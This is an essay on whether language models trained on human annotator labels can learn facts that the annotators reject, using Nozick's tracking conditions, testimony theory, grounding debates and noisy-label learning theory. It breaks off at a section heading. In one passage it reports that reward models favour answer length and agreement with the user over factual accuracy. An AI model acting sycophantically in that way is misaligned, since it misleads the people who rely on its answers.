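# Can AI systems learn the truth from annotators who reject it?

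## How do human judgements enter a language model, and how can they be wrong?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of text that people wrote. They then adjust it using judgements from annotators, also called raters, whom they pay or ask to write example answers, mark claims as true or false, or pick the better of two replies. What a model outputs about the world therefore depends on what people thought, and people are sometimes wrong. Some of their mistakes are slips, but others are sincere beliefs. An annotator may be sure that the Earth is a few thousand years old and mark every answer accordingly. A model trained on those judgements might learn the fact, the annotator's belief about the fact, or some mixture that varies with the subject.

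### From text to reward

In pretraining, the first phase, the model learns to predict text from the internet and books. Nobody labels this text as true or false, but it still contains human judgements, because people decided what was worth writing. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a pretrained model tends to reproduce the patterns in its text, including harmful and biased ones. A model trained on both geology textbooks and creationist pamphlets learns to continue either.

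Post-training, the stage after pretraining, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which annotators write example answers for the model to imitate. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) give the quantity this training minimizes, which is the average of −log p(y | x), where x is a prompt, y is the annotator's answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true, so the model is trained to imitate wrong answers in the same way as right ones.

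Annotators can also give correctness labels, marking a claim or an answer from the model as right or wrong. Coyne's sample question is "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" Developers can use these labels to remove example answers marked wrong or to train a model that grades new answers.

Preference training requires less of annotators. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces two or more answers to a prompt and an annotator ranks them. Coyne describes the next steps. The developers combine the rankings of several annotators, for instance by majority vote. They train a second model, the reward model, on these rankings to predict how highly annotators would score any answer. Then they adjust the language model to produce answers with higher predicted scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut,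 skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the annotators' choices.

A standard formula connects choices to scores. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give it for sequences of actions. For two answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), it comes down to

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

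Suppose 70% of annotators prefer an answer that gives the Earth's age as 6,000 years to one that gives it as 4.5 billion. The best-fitting scores then put the false answer ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training for the highest score favours the false answer every time the question comes up, not just 70% of the time. Developers reduce this effect by penalising the model for moving far from where it started. In their experiments with DPO, Ye and colleagues found that unreliable comparisons need a heavy penalty, which also stops the model from unlearning errors it learned from bad example answers.

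### What post-training adds and what it brings out

On one influential view, annotators can't spoil much if the model has already read the geology. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's knowledge and abilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training mostly selects the format and style in which the model expresses them. The hypothesis was long too vague to test, and critics objected that performance on many tasks keeps rising with more fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made it measurable in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and measure how much shorter that program can be when it can use a pretrained model's weights. For mathematics problems, translation and instruction-following,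 they found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes could sometimes bring out strong performance. Reaching the best scores typically took megabytes to gigabytes with a model that had only been pretrained, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude.

Post-training makes a model's existing abilities easy to use. There is more direct evidence on whether it can also add new facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them, counting a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer under repeated prompting. When they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of known and unknown facts, it fitted the unknown ones much more slowly, and as it did fit them, its answers to other questions got worse.

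In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the experiment with newer open models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the first pass or two through the data, the small model Qwen 2.5-1.5B learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93%. That accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model began to learn the unknown facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall.

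By the end of fine-tuning, the Qwen model correctly answered about 95% of the questions whose answers it hadn't known before, so fine-tuning can add new content to a model if it continues long enough. But these answers were true facts that the model lacked, whereas an annotator with a false belief supplies an answer that contradicts the one the model would already have given.

Comparisons of models' internal activations before and after post-training also support the view that knowledge mostly stays in place. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, gave models pairs of true and false statements and copied activations from the true run into the false one to find where this flipped the model's verdict. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, the resulting maps for the pretrained and post-trained versions correlated at about 0.98 or higher. Activations from the pretrained version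 nearly always still worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed, which suggests that post-training had added representations of its own. However, *Represented but misread* (2026) found that in some models, including Gemma 3, the information available at the point where the model gives its answer declined after post-training even though the representation of the text remained, so a model can retain a fact that doesn't reach its output.

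Bad annotators can still do harm. If post-training mainly selects among things a model has already learned, it can select badly. For example, the pretraining text also taught the model how young-Earth believers write, so annotators who share that belief could get the model to write that way without teaching it anything new.

### Four ways for an annotator to fail

Annotators sometimes choose the wrong label because they misread a "not", hit the wrong key, or get tired towards the end of a shift. These mistakes are random errors if they follow no pattern that a model could learn. A wrong label that follows a pattern is a systematic error, and a model can learn that pattern.

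Slips can follow a pattern. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work bias labels in a consistent direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied annotators' inconsistency in two preference datasets and found that it was systematic and leaned in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Judgements of harm depend on values as well as facts, so this figure does not carry over to true-or-false labels, but it is still a good reason not to assume that careless errors average out.

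Annotators can also be wrong because they lack knowledge. Someone who has never heard of radiometric dating cannot tell a sound account of it from a garbled one and has to guess. The resulting errors are seldom random, because people guess based on length, polish or a familiar word. For this reason, Ye and colleagues expect errors on complex writing tasks to be mostly systematic, arising from failures of reasoning or from social bias.

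Annotators may also sincerely believe something false. Such an annotator is not guessing and may be the most consistent person on the panel, so a filter that removes inconsistent annotators will keep her. Dandekar and colleagues showed experimentally, in a rather different setting, that changing what people believed about an artificial agent's abilities significantly changed which of its behaviours they preferred. In their illustration, an annotator wants what everyone wants from a car but wrongly thinks a self-driving car will steer perfectly. She therefore prefers the short road along a cliff, and a car that learns from this preference may go over the edge.

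Finally, annotators can reward something other than truth, even when they know what is true. They may rate an answer higher because it is pleasant, sides with their own group, or sounds confident. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists the preference for a fluent wrong answer among the common sources of error in preference data. *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes the stronger claim that raters often pick a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one, but it is a philosophical essay and does not measure this. As such ratings would lead us to expect, reward models often give more weight to an answer's length, or to its agreement with the user, than to factual correctness, according to the workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*. Agreeing with a user's view even when it is false is called sycophancy.

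### What annotators believe and what they write down

Language models are trained on the labels annotators give, which can differ from what the annotators believe, and surveys of the American public show by how much. In 2012 the General Social Survey asked half its respondents whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals, and 48% answered "true". The other half saw the same statement preceded by "according to the theory of evolution", and 72% answered "true". *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014*, from the National Center for Science Education, an American group that defends the teaching of evolution, reports that a preface mentioning astronomers raised the figure for the Big Bang from 39% to 60%. The Cultural Cognition Project, which studies how group identity shapes views of fact, reports a similar increase, from 55% to 81%, and finds no correlation between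 saying one believes in evolution and understanding it.

Many people, then, can state what science holds but decline to endorse it. The National Science Board's *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018) cautions that mentioning scientists may tip respondents off. But it also found that the prefaced evolution question correlates more strongly with general scientific knowledge. People who got it right scored 1.7 points higher on a nine-point scale than people who got it wrong, compared with 1.1 points for the original wording. The possibility of a hint matters less to someone collecting labels than to a pollster, because a label can be correct even if a hint prompted it.

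The labels therefore depend heavily on the instructions. Coyne distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement, answering as they think the designers would, from annotators who supply their own evidence about the facts. A creationist can do the first job well. If a guide tells her to follow mainstream geology, she can mark "the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old" as true while still disbelieving it. If asked what she herself thinks, she will mark it false. A guide helps only as far as she can apply it, and she may be unable to work out what a geologist would say about the chemistry of zircon crystals. Someone who privately accepts the science may also label against it out of loyalty.

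### A panel that is wrong about the Earth's age

Suppose a panel of annotators labels 1,000 claims as true or false, with no instructions beyond the question itself. Nine hundred of the claims are unrelated to the Earth's age, such as claims about capital cities, boiling points and the dates of battles. On these, each annotator errs at random 10% of the time. The other 100 claims depend on the Earth's age. On those, 70% of the panel answer wrongly because they believe the Earth is under 10,000 years old, and the remaining 30% answer correctly.

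The panel is hypothetical, and 70% is far above the share in the general public. In a 2009 survey described in NCSE's *Just How Many Young-Earth Creationists Are There in the U.S.?*, 18% of respondents agreed that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old. More people hold the separate belief that human beings were created recently. In a July 2026 poll by Research Co. (2026), 39% of Americans held that belief, as did 57% of those aged 55 and over. In Canada the figure was 20%, according to Research Co.'s *Canadians and Americans at Odds on Origin of Humans on Earth* (2026). A developer who recruits from one age group, region or congregation could easily end up with a majority that no national sample would show.

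The average annotator on this panel gets 160 labels wrong, 90 by accident and 70 by conviction. If the panel is large and the developer takes the majority verdict on each claim, nearly all the accidental errors disappear. The labels improve from 84% correct to about 90%, but practically every remaining error is about the age of the Earth. The developer can't detect these errors from the level of agreement, because two annotators picked at random agree on 58% of the Earth's-age claims whether the 70% or the 30% are right.

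The developer then fine-tunes a pretrained model on these labels and asks it questions the panel never saw, such as how old a rock from western Greenland is, why trilobites lie in deeper layers than dinosaurs, and how long the tides have been slowing the Earth's rotation. The model might give the geologist's answer every time, as if the believers' labels were noise. It might instead have learned to predict the panel's answers, and so be right about capital cities but wrong on any question that involves deep time. Or the errors might be limited to questions worded much like the 100 claims, so that the model denies that the Earth is old but still dates the Greenland rock to 3.8 billion years.

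## What would it mean for a machine to track the truth?

A model trained on the panel's labels might give the right age for the Greenland rock without tracking the truth. It could have hit on the number by luck, or copied annotators who happened to be right about that one rock. The same problem arises with people. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described believers who had good reasons for a true belief but were right only by accident. Most philosophers agreed that such people lack knowledge, and philosophers have argued ever since about what condition would rule out this kind of accident.

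### Nozick's two conditions

Robert Nozick proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that a person knows a claim if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief meets two further conditions, which philosophers now call sensitivity and adherence.

- Sensitivity: if p were false, the person would not believe it.
- Adherence: if p were true, the person would believe it.

Both conditions concern situations that may never have happened, so applying them requires a rule for choosing which situations to consider. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) gives the usual rule in terms of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have been. Sensitivity depends on the closest worlds where p is false, meaning those that otherwise differ least from ours, and adherence depends on the closest worlds where p is true.

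Together the conditions amount to what Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, calls a "stable causal relationship" between a fact and someone's belief in it. The stability comes from adherence. Barrington notes that this condition covers nearby worlds as well as the actual one, so it isn't redundant even when p is true and the person already believes it. In an example Nozick borrowed from Gilbert Harman, newspapers correctly report that a dictator has died, and then every news outlet in the country falsely denies it. One man misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. He doesn't seem to know it, because he could so easily have heard the denials and changed his mind like everyone else.

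Nozick also saw that the conditions need to hold the believer's method fixed. A grandmother sees her grandson across the table and believes he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed he was well. Her belief fails the simple test, but she plainly knows he is well because she can see him. Nozick therefore asked what she would believe if the boy were ill and she were still judging by looking at him. Becker and Black (2012) agree that the theory is "a non-starter" without a restriction like this, but defining what counts as the same method has been a problem for the theory ever since.

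### Objections and rivals

Nozick's theory allows someone to know a thing without knowing what obviously follows from it. The teaching site Philosophy A Level gives the standard example. A woman knows she has hands, because if she had lost them in an accident she would have noticed. If she has hands, she isn't a bodiless brain fed false experiences by a computer. But she doesn't know that she isn't such a brain, because if she were, everything would seem the same and she would still believe she wasn't.

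Saul Kripke found a case that is harder to dismiss. A visitor looks at a real red barn in a field where someone could have put up convincing fake barns in any colour but red. By Nozick's conditions, she knows that there is a red barn in front of her but not that there is a barn, since without the real one she might have been fooled by a white fake. Nozick and Fred Dretske, who held a similar theory, accepted that someone can know one thing without knowing what follows from it. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* presents a version of tracking, based on the believer's reasons, that avoids this result.

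The oddity matters less for machines. A model could date the Greenland rock to 3.8 billion years and also deny that the Earth is old. These answers contradict each other, but nothing prevents the model's weights from producing both. The model could track one claim and not the other, and a theory that applies to each claim separately describes such a model quite well.

Another counterexample shows that a belief can follow the facts for the wrong reasons. Neil Sinhababu and John Williams imagined a clock designed to run backwards from five o'clock between four and five in the afternoon. Someone wakes from a nap at exactly 4:30, the only moment in that hour when the clock is right, and believes it. Had it been 4:31, the clock would have shown 4:29 and she wouldn't have believed it was 4:30. Her belief seems both sensitive and adherent, but few people would call it knowledge. Murray Clarke, Fred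 Adams and John Barker replied that adherence does fail here and that the objection mistakes her method. *Still Stuck on the Backward Clock* (Williams, 2017) rejects both replies. The example suggests that a single correct answer is weak evidence that a model tracks the truth, even if that answer would have changed with the facts, because the model's answers in nearby cases may all be wrong.

Nozick's conditions can also be too strict. In an example of Ernest Sosa's, a man drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes, a minute later, that it has reached the basement. Surely he knows this. But if the bag had snagged on the way, he would still believe it had reached the basement, so his belief isn't sensitive.

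Sosa, and later Duncan Pritchard, preferred a condition called safety. A belief is safe if the person isn't wrong in nearby worlds where they form it in the same way. If bags almost never snag, the man's belief is safe. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed, uses a simpler measure, the proportion of true beliefs that a way of forming beliefs tends to produce. It has its own version of the trouble about methods, known as the generality problem. The process behind any belief can be described broadly ("eyesight") or narrowly ("eyesight at dusk, without glasses"), and the success rate depends on the description.

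Arithmetic shows a further limit on sensitivity. There is no possible world where 7 + 5 is 13, so we can't ask what the believer would do in one, and Nozick relied on adherence alone for such truths. A developer checking labels on mathematics problems can't vary the facts either, though she can still vary everything else.

### When the facts change and the annotators don't

Nozick's conditions are about beliefs, and it is doubtful whether a language model has any. Philosophers commonly hold that a belief, unlike something merely imagined, is correct only if it is true, and *Are language models rational?* (2024) applies this point to language models. Calling a model's outputs beliefs therefore assumes much of what is in question. Replacing "believes p" with "answers that p" avoids the assumption and leaves conditions that one could test.

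Some definitions of knowledge wouldn't help. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) considers one in which a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank", and mentions an extreme version in which the bank contains anything the model outputs. Under the extreme version, the panel's model would know that the Earth is 6,000 years old.

If the Greenland rock had formed 3.0 billion years ago instead of 3.8 billion, the uranium in its crystals would have had less time to decay. Laboratories would have published a lower age, and the geology texts in the pretraining data would contain it. The young-Earth believers on the panel would still give the same labels, because their view of the Earth's age never depended on uranium. A model that tracks the rock's age would now answer 3.0 billion, while a model that has learned to predict the panel would answer as before.

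To test adherence, we change the panel instead of the rock. We recruit new annotators in another city and train the model again. If the model tracks the truth, it gives the same correct answer with either panel.

| What changes | A model that tracks the truth | A model that predicts the panel |
|---|---|---|
| The facts, but not the panel's opinions | Changes its answer | Keeps its answer |
| The panel's opinions, but not the facts | Keeps its answer | Changes its answer |
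| Both together | Changes its answer | Changes its answer |

Most ordinary claims fall in the bottom row. When Kazakhstan moved its capital from Almaty in 1997, informed people changed their minds about what the capital was, and a model that merely predicted their opinions would have changed its answer too. On the panel's 900 claims about capitals, boiling points and battles, a model could score almost perfectly either by tracking the truth or by predicting opinions. Only the 100 claims about the Earth's age can show which of these a model is doing, and a developer who averages over all 1,000 will hardly notice them.

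It also matters whose opinions stay fixed. In the story about the rock, the panel's opinions stayed the same but the geologists' did not, and the new age reached the model through them. Hold every human observation and opinion fixed, and a model trained only on text can't respond to the change at all. It can track a fact only as far as somebody's measurements or writings already do. (Those people needn't have drawn the conclusion themselves. A published table of readings may support a result that nobody has noticed.)

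When the facts change also matters. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) distinguishes between constraints a model inherits because people corrected the texts it learned from and constraints that can still correct it now. In his example, a calibrated instrument may produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", with logs and later checks that would expose an error. A text-only system may produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in reports of that kind. The sentence means the same in both cases and may be true in both. But once training has ended, a new change in the sample can't affect what the text-only system writes unless something such as a search tool or a sensor supplies the information. For a finished model, then, "if the facts were different" has to mean that they were different before the data was collected.

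Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick, to mean any patterned support that gives reason to expect success to carry over to nearby cases. He predicts that feedback from human preferences, such as those of annotators, should improve how well a model converses before it improves how far the facts constrain its answers. He proposes this prediction as a test of his framework but has not yet tested it.

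Models also have methods, in the sense that the same weights can reach an answer by different routes. A model may draw on what the panel rewarded when asked how old a rock is, but on the textbooks when asked what age geologists give it. It might therefore pass Nozick's test under one wording and fail under the other. To pass under both, it would have to distinguish what someone believes from what is true, and early models did this unevenly. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested fifteen models, since superseded. When a user stated a false belief and asked whether he held it, the models correctly confirmed that he did only 54.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80.7% for beliefs ascribed to a third person.

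Considering safety reveals a danger that a developer with correct labels might miss. In the Research Co. poll, 39% of Americans believed that human beings were created recently. If they label according to that belief and everyone else labels correctly, the majority verdict of nine annotators drawn at random from that population will be wrong about a quarter of the time. A developer whose nine annotators happen to return the correct verdict has true labels, and a model that learns from them gives true answers, but both the labels and the answers could easily have been false.

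Reliabilism gives a less definite result. A model that reproduces the majority verdicts of the hypothetical panel is right on about 90% of the 1,000 claims but on almost none of those about the Earth's age. Suppose it correctly states that trilobites lie in deeper rock than dinosaurs. The process behind that answer is about 90% reliable if described as "answering factual questions" but almost entirely unreliable if described as "answering questions about the distant past", and reliabilism doesn't determine which description to use. A developer has a practical reason to prefer the narrower one, since the model's errors are concentrated in questions about the distant past.

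### The creationist teacher

A model learns nearly everything from what people write, so it is in a similar position to someone who has to rely on what others tell them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* counts any case where one person tells another something as testimony. In this broad sense, an annotator who marks a claim "true" is testifying to the developer.

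On one long-held view of testimony, a listener can come to know something from a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it herself, because she can't pass on knowledge she doesn't have. Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection concerns Stella, a primary-school teacher and devout creationist who thinks evolutionary theory is false. Stella also recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports the theory, and she believes a teacher has a duty to present what the evidence supports. So she consults good sources, prepares careful notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils believe her. Lackey concludes that they now know it, although Stella doesn't, since a person can't know what she doesn't believe.

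In another of Lackey's cases, a brain injury and unusual surgery have left a speaker named Bertha with two consistent defects. She mistakes deer for horses, and when she means to report a horse, she lies and says "deer". She does the same with other animals, so nearly everything she tells people about the wildlife around her is true, although nearly all her beliefs about it are false. Lackey concludes that listeners learn from a speaker's statements, and that the reliability of those statements is what matters.

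Defenders of the older view answer that the biologists who wrote Stella's books knew what they were writing about, and that their knowledge reached the children through her. This reply keeps the idea that testimony passes knowledge along, but gives up the requirement that each speaker have it. Peter Graham offers a case without the experts. A creationist teacher who has mastered the theory finds a fossil on a school trip and tells her pupils what it shows about the ancient inhabitants of the place, which nobody knew before. She doesn't believe it herself, so if the pupils come to know it, nobody passed that knowledge to them.

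Another defence is that Stella only repeats other people's words, and so isn't really testifying. On this view, genuine testimony comes from someone who understands the matter and stands behind what she says. This would rule out a person who reads out a script she can't follow, but it fits Stella badly, because she chose her sources, wrote her own notes and would presumably notice a garbled sentence in them. It fits Graham's teacher even less well.

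Bertha is a harder case for Lackey. It seems a fluke that her two defects cancel out, and flukes caused the trouble in Gettier's cases. A listener who learned about the surgery would have reason to stop relying on her. But a source can be reliable even if it became so by accident. If the defects are stable, Bertha's reports about animals will stay accurate, and someone who needs to know whether there are deer in the woods could reasonably ask her.

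Even when a speaker knows something, listeners may not be able to learn it from him. Dretske described George, who can recognise a Bordeaux by its taste and so knows when he is drinking one. George also thinks that Tuscany is in France and that Chianti is a Bordeaux. When he drinks a Bordeaux and says so, he speaks from knowledge, but he would have said the same of a Chianti. Dretske thought that George's listeners therefore can't learn from him what the wine is. Some annotators are like George. They know that a claim is true, but they would also have marked a similar false claim "true".

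### What a disbelieving annotator can still supply

Under both views, we should reject the labels of an annotator who marks "the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old" false because she believes it is false. The views differ on an annotator who believes the claim is false but marks it true because the guide requires her to follow mainstream geology. If each speaker must have knowledge to pass it on, her label passes on none. If only someone earlier in the chain must have known, her label can pass on the knowledge of the geologists behind the guide. If reliable statements are enough, her label is as good as a geologist's on any claim she labels as reliably as a geologist would.

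Many people could do this job. Judging by the General Social Survey's experiment with the evolution question, roughly a quarter of Americans would give the scientific answer if asked for it, but not otherwise.

The case for looking only at annotators' statements is very strong when explaining what the model learns. The formula for supervised fine-tuning includes the annotator's answer but nothing about her state of mind. If two annotators submit identical labels and everything else in training is the same, the developer gets the same model from either, even if one believes every label and the other believes none.

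But the developer will want more labels, and will ask the model questions that no label covers. Here the annotator's beliefs become useful evidence. Suppose the guide settles 60 of the 100 claims about the Earth's age, and a creationist annotator has to use her own judgement on the other 40. She gets the 60 right and the 40 wrong. A developer who checks the annotator's labels using the guide's examples will find no errors and may conclude that the annotator's beliefs make no difference.

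An annotator can resemble Bertha. Suppose a young-Earth believer labels a batch of claims that are all about the Earth's age, but she mixes up the "true" and "false" buttons. Her labels are all correct. If the developer explains the buttons to her, her labels will all be wrong from then on. They were reliable only while both mistakes lasted, and the developer could not have told that from her accuracy.

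The transmission view is therefore useful in practice even if it is wrong about knowledge. An annotator who knows why a claim is true will probably get related claims right without help, while one who follows a guide will get them right where the guide covers them. The second annotator's labels track the truth by Nozick's conditions, but they do so through the guide. If geologists revised the age of the Earth and someone updated the guide, her labels would change too, whatever she believed.

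### Could human approval fix what a model's states are about?

So far we have assumed that when a model outputs "3.8 billion years", the words are about a rock. Some critics deny this. If they are right, a model can't track facts about rocks in any full sense, because nothing in it refers to rocks. A more specific worry is that a system whose only contact with the world is human text and verdicts might represent only what humans approve of.

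Stevan Harnad stated the general difficulty, the symbol grounding problem, in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each unfamiliar string leads only to others, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. Harnad thought that computer programs that only shuffle symbols are in the same position, and that any meaning their outputs have comes from the people who read them.

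Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. They defined form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) recounts that they defined meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. In their thought experiment, two castaways on separate islands talk by undersea cable. An octopus taps the line, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one castaway. It has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the person who reads them. Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail when someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models often give plausible replies to questions like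 that, which weakens the prediction but doesn't settle whether the replies mean anything to the model.

In their reply, Coelho Mollo and Millière first distinguish five things that people call grounding. The relevant one here is referential grounding, which is whatever connects a representation to the thing it represents. Following a widely held family of theories in the philosophy of mind, they require that an internal state carry information about something in the world, and that the system acquired or kept that state because of the information it carried. Nerve cells in the visual cortex represent edges because they respond to edges and because natural selection favoured animals whose cells did so. The system's history also explains how a representation can be wrong. A cell that fires when there is no edge is failing to do what evolution preserved it to do.

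The information requirement is the easier one for a language model to meet. The people who wrote its training text interacted with the world, so patterns in the text contain information about the world. Most people, too, have only heard or read about enriched uranium, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on preference training to meet the history requirement. In their example, judges compare pairs of answers solely by which contains more truth, and DPO shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. Training then strengthens internal states that help the model give true answers, so those states acquire the function of carrying information about the world. A state can have this function and sometimes fail at it, so the model needn't always be accurate. They quote Grindrod's objection that it would be odd for such a marginal stage of training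 to decide whether a system's states are about anything. They reply that this stage can give a model a new standard of success without explaining its impressive abilities, because how good a system's outputs are is a separate question from whether they have meaning of their own.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, and found that it had developed an internal record of the board. When they altered that record so that a piece changed sides, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Keeping track of the board was an efficient way to predict the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière caution that a game has fixed rules and clear-cut facts, which most written language lacks.

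Their main argument depends on judges who can tell which answer is true. If the young-Earth panel judges instead, training strengthens whatever states help the model produce answers the panel likes. Those answers are true for the 900 ordinary claims but mostly false for the other 100. One could conclude that the states' function is to represent the Earth's age, which they do incorrectly, or that their function is to represent what the panel will approve, which they do correctly.

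Philosophers discuss a similar puzzle about frogs, which snap at flies but also at small dark pellets. A common argument that the frog's visual system represents more than small dark things is that the system survived because it helped the frog's ancestors catch food, and pellets didn't feed them. The same argument doesn't work for the panel's model, because approval alone drives its training, and a true answer that the panel dislikes gets no reward. Approval explains all 1,000 verdicts, while truth explains about 900. Wojciech Kryszak raised a related objection in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's later summary of their paper, that a human being still judges success in these systems.

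One answer is that developers also select among finished models, and if they discard those that fail tests based on independent measurements, the selection depends partly on truth. Another is that the two descriptions make different predictions about new questions, so choosing between them is partly an empirical matter. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that worrying about exactly which content a state has is misguided once we treat representation as a scientific notion. They also allow that a model's contents may not match human concepts at all.

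Other philosophers reject the approach. Reynolds reports Ruyant's conclusion that such systems represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions, not the world. Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that grounding is something living organisms achieve through encounters with a world that matters to them, and that no training on text could supply it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions the value of referential grounding if it isn't evidence that a model understands language.

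Reference to the world helps less with the question about annotators than one might hope. Reynolds points out that a system can have states that refer to the world and still be unable to detect a new error about it. The claim "The Earth is 6,000 years old", for example, must be about the Earth to be false. A model could therefore meet every condition for reference and still repeat the annotators' mistake indefinitely.

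### The charge of indifference

Another complaint comes from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. Frankfurt argued that a liar pays attention to the truth because he wants to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true as long as it serves his purpose. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to language models in *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024). They argued that the system is designed to produce text that resembles human writing, so its errors and its successes come from the same disregard for truth. They called this soft bullshit, which requires no intention to deceive.

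One answer is that a program with no attitudes can't be indifferent to truth, because indifference is itself an attitude. The notion of soft bullshit is meant to avoid this problem by requiring only a lack of concern for truth. But that makes the notion too broad. A pocket calculator also lacks concern for truth, and nobody calls its sums bullshit, presumably because they depend so closely on the arithmetic.

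Another answer, suggested by Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, is that training that rewards factual accuracy gives a model a standard of success that depends on the world, whether or not pretraining does. Researchers would need to measure how far real preference training has this effect or the opposite one. The answer also works only where the people giving the rewards can recognise accuracy.

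It seems better to ask whether a model's answer would change if the facts were different, which is the sensitivity test again, than to ask whether the model cares about the truth. The charge of indifference can then hold for one subject and fail for another. A model that predicts the panel's answers isn't indifferent to the truth about capital cities, because the panel's opinions follow the facts there, but it is indifferent to the truth about the age of the Earth, where they don't. The annotators are not bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense, because a sincere young-Earth believer cares about the truth but is mistaken about it. So a model can be indifferent to the truth on a subject even if everyone who trained it cared about getting that subject right.

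## Can truth be recovered from wrong labels in principle?

Computer scientists proved decades ago that a learning algorithm can find the true labeling rule even when nearly half of its labels are wrong, as long as the errors are random. The proof doesn't cover annotators whose errors come from a shared belief.

### Random flips

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagined a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by having every traveller searched. Some searches give the wrong verdict because the searcher misses a stash or somebody has hidden contraband in an innocent person's luggage. In their model, each verdict has the same probability r of being wrong, whoever the traveller is.

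The same model fits annotators who make slips. Take a group of claims that look alike to the learner, and let q be the share of them that are true. An annotator marks a claim "true" either because it is true and she labels it correctly, or because it is false and she slips:

P(label "true") = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r = (1 − 2r)q + r.

With r at 0.1, a true claim gets the label "true" 90% of the time and a false claim gets it 10% of the time. With r at 0.4, the figures are 60% and 40%. In both cases "true" is the more common label exactly when q is above one half, so a learner that predicts the more common label predicts the truth. At r = 0.5, q drops out of the formula and the labels carry no information. Above 0.5, the factor (1 − 2r) is negative and the learner predicts the opposite of the truth. Angluin and Laird therefore assumed that r is below one half. They pointed out that labels with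 70% errors are equally good evidence for the opposite rule with 30% errors.

They proved that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels works under this assumption. A rule that is wrong about a fraction d of cases disagrees, on average, with r + d(1 − 2r) of the labels. The true rule has d = 0, so given enough labels it disagrees with the fewest. Noise narrows the gap between the true rule and the others, so the learner needs more data. The number of labels in their bound grows with 1/(1 − 2r)², which makes it sixteen times as large at 40% error as at 10%.

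Real annotators may err more in one direction than in the other. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues allowed one error rate for true claims and another for false ones in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. Suppose a cautious annotator rejects 40% of true claims but accepts only 10% of false ones. If a claim has probability q of being true, its chance of a "true" label is 0.5q + 0.1. This exceeds one half only when q is above 0.8, so a learner that predicts the more likely label will reject many claims that are probably true. The learner can correct for this by accepting any claim whose chance of a "true" label is above 35%, the chance when q is one half. Natarajan and colleagues proved that corrections like this work, given enough data, as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1. On one synthetic dataset, their methods were over 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted.

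According to *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), the only difficulty with noise of this kind is finding the threshold. A learner can rank the claims from least to most probably true directly from the noisy labels, but the ranking is reversed if the two error rates add up to more than 1.

### Errors that depend on the claim

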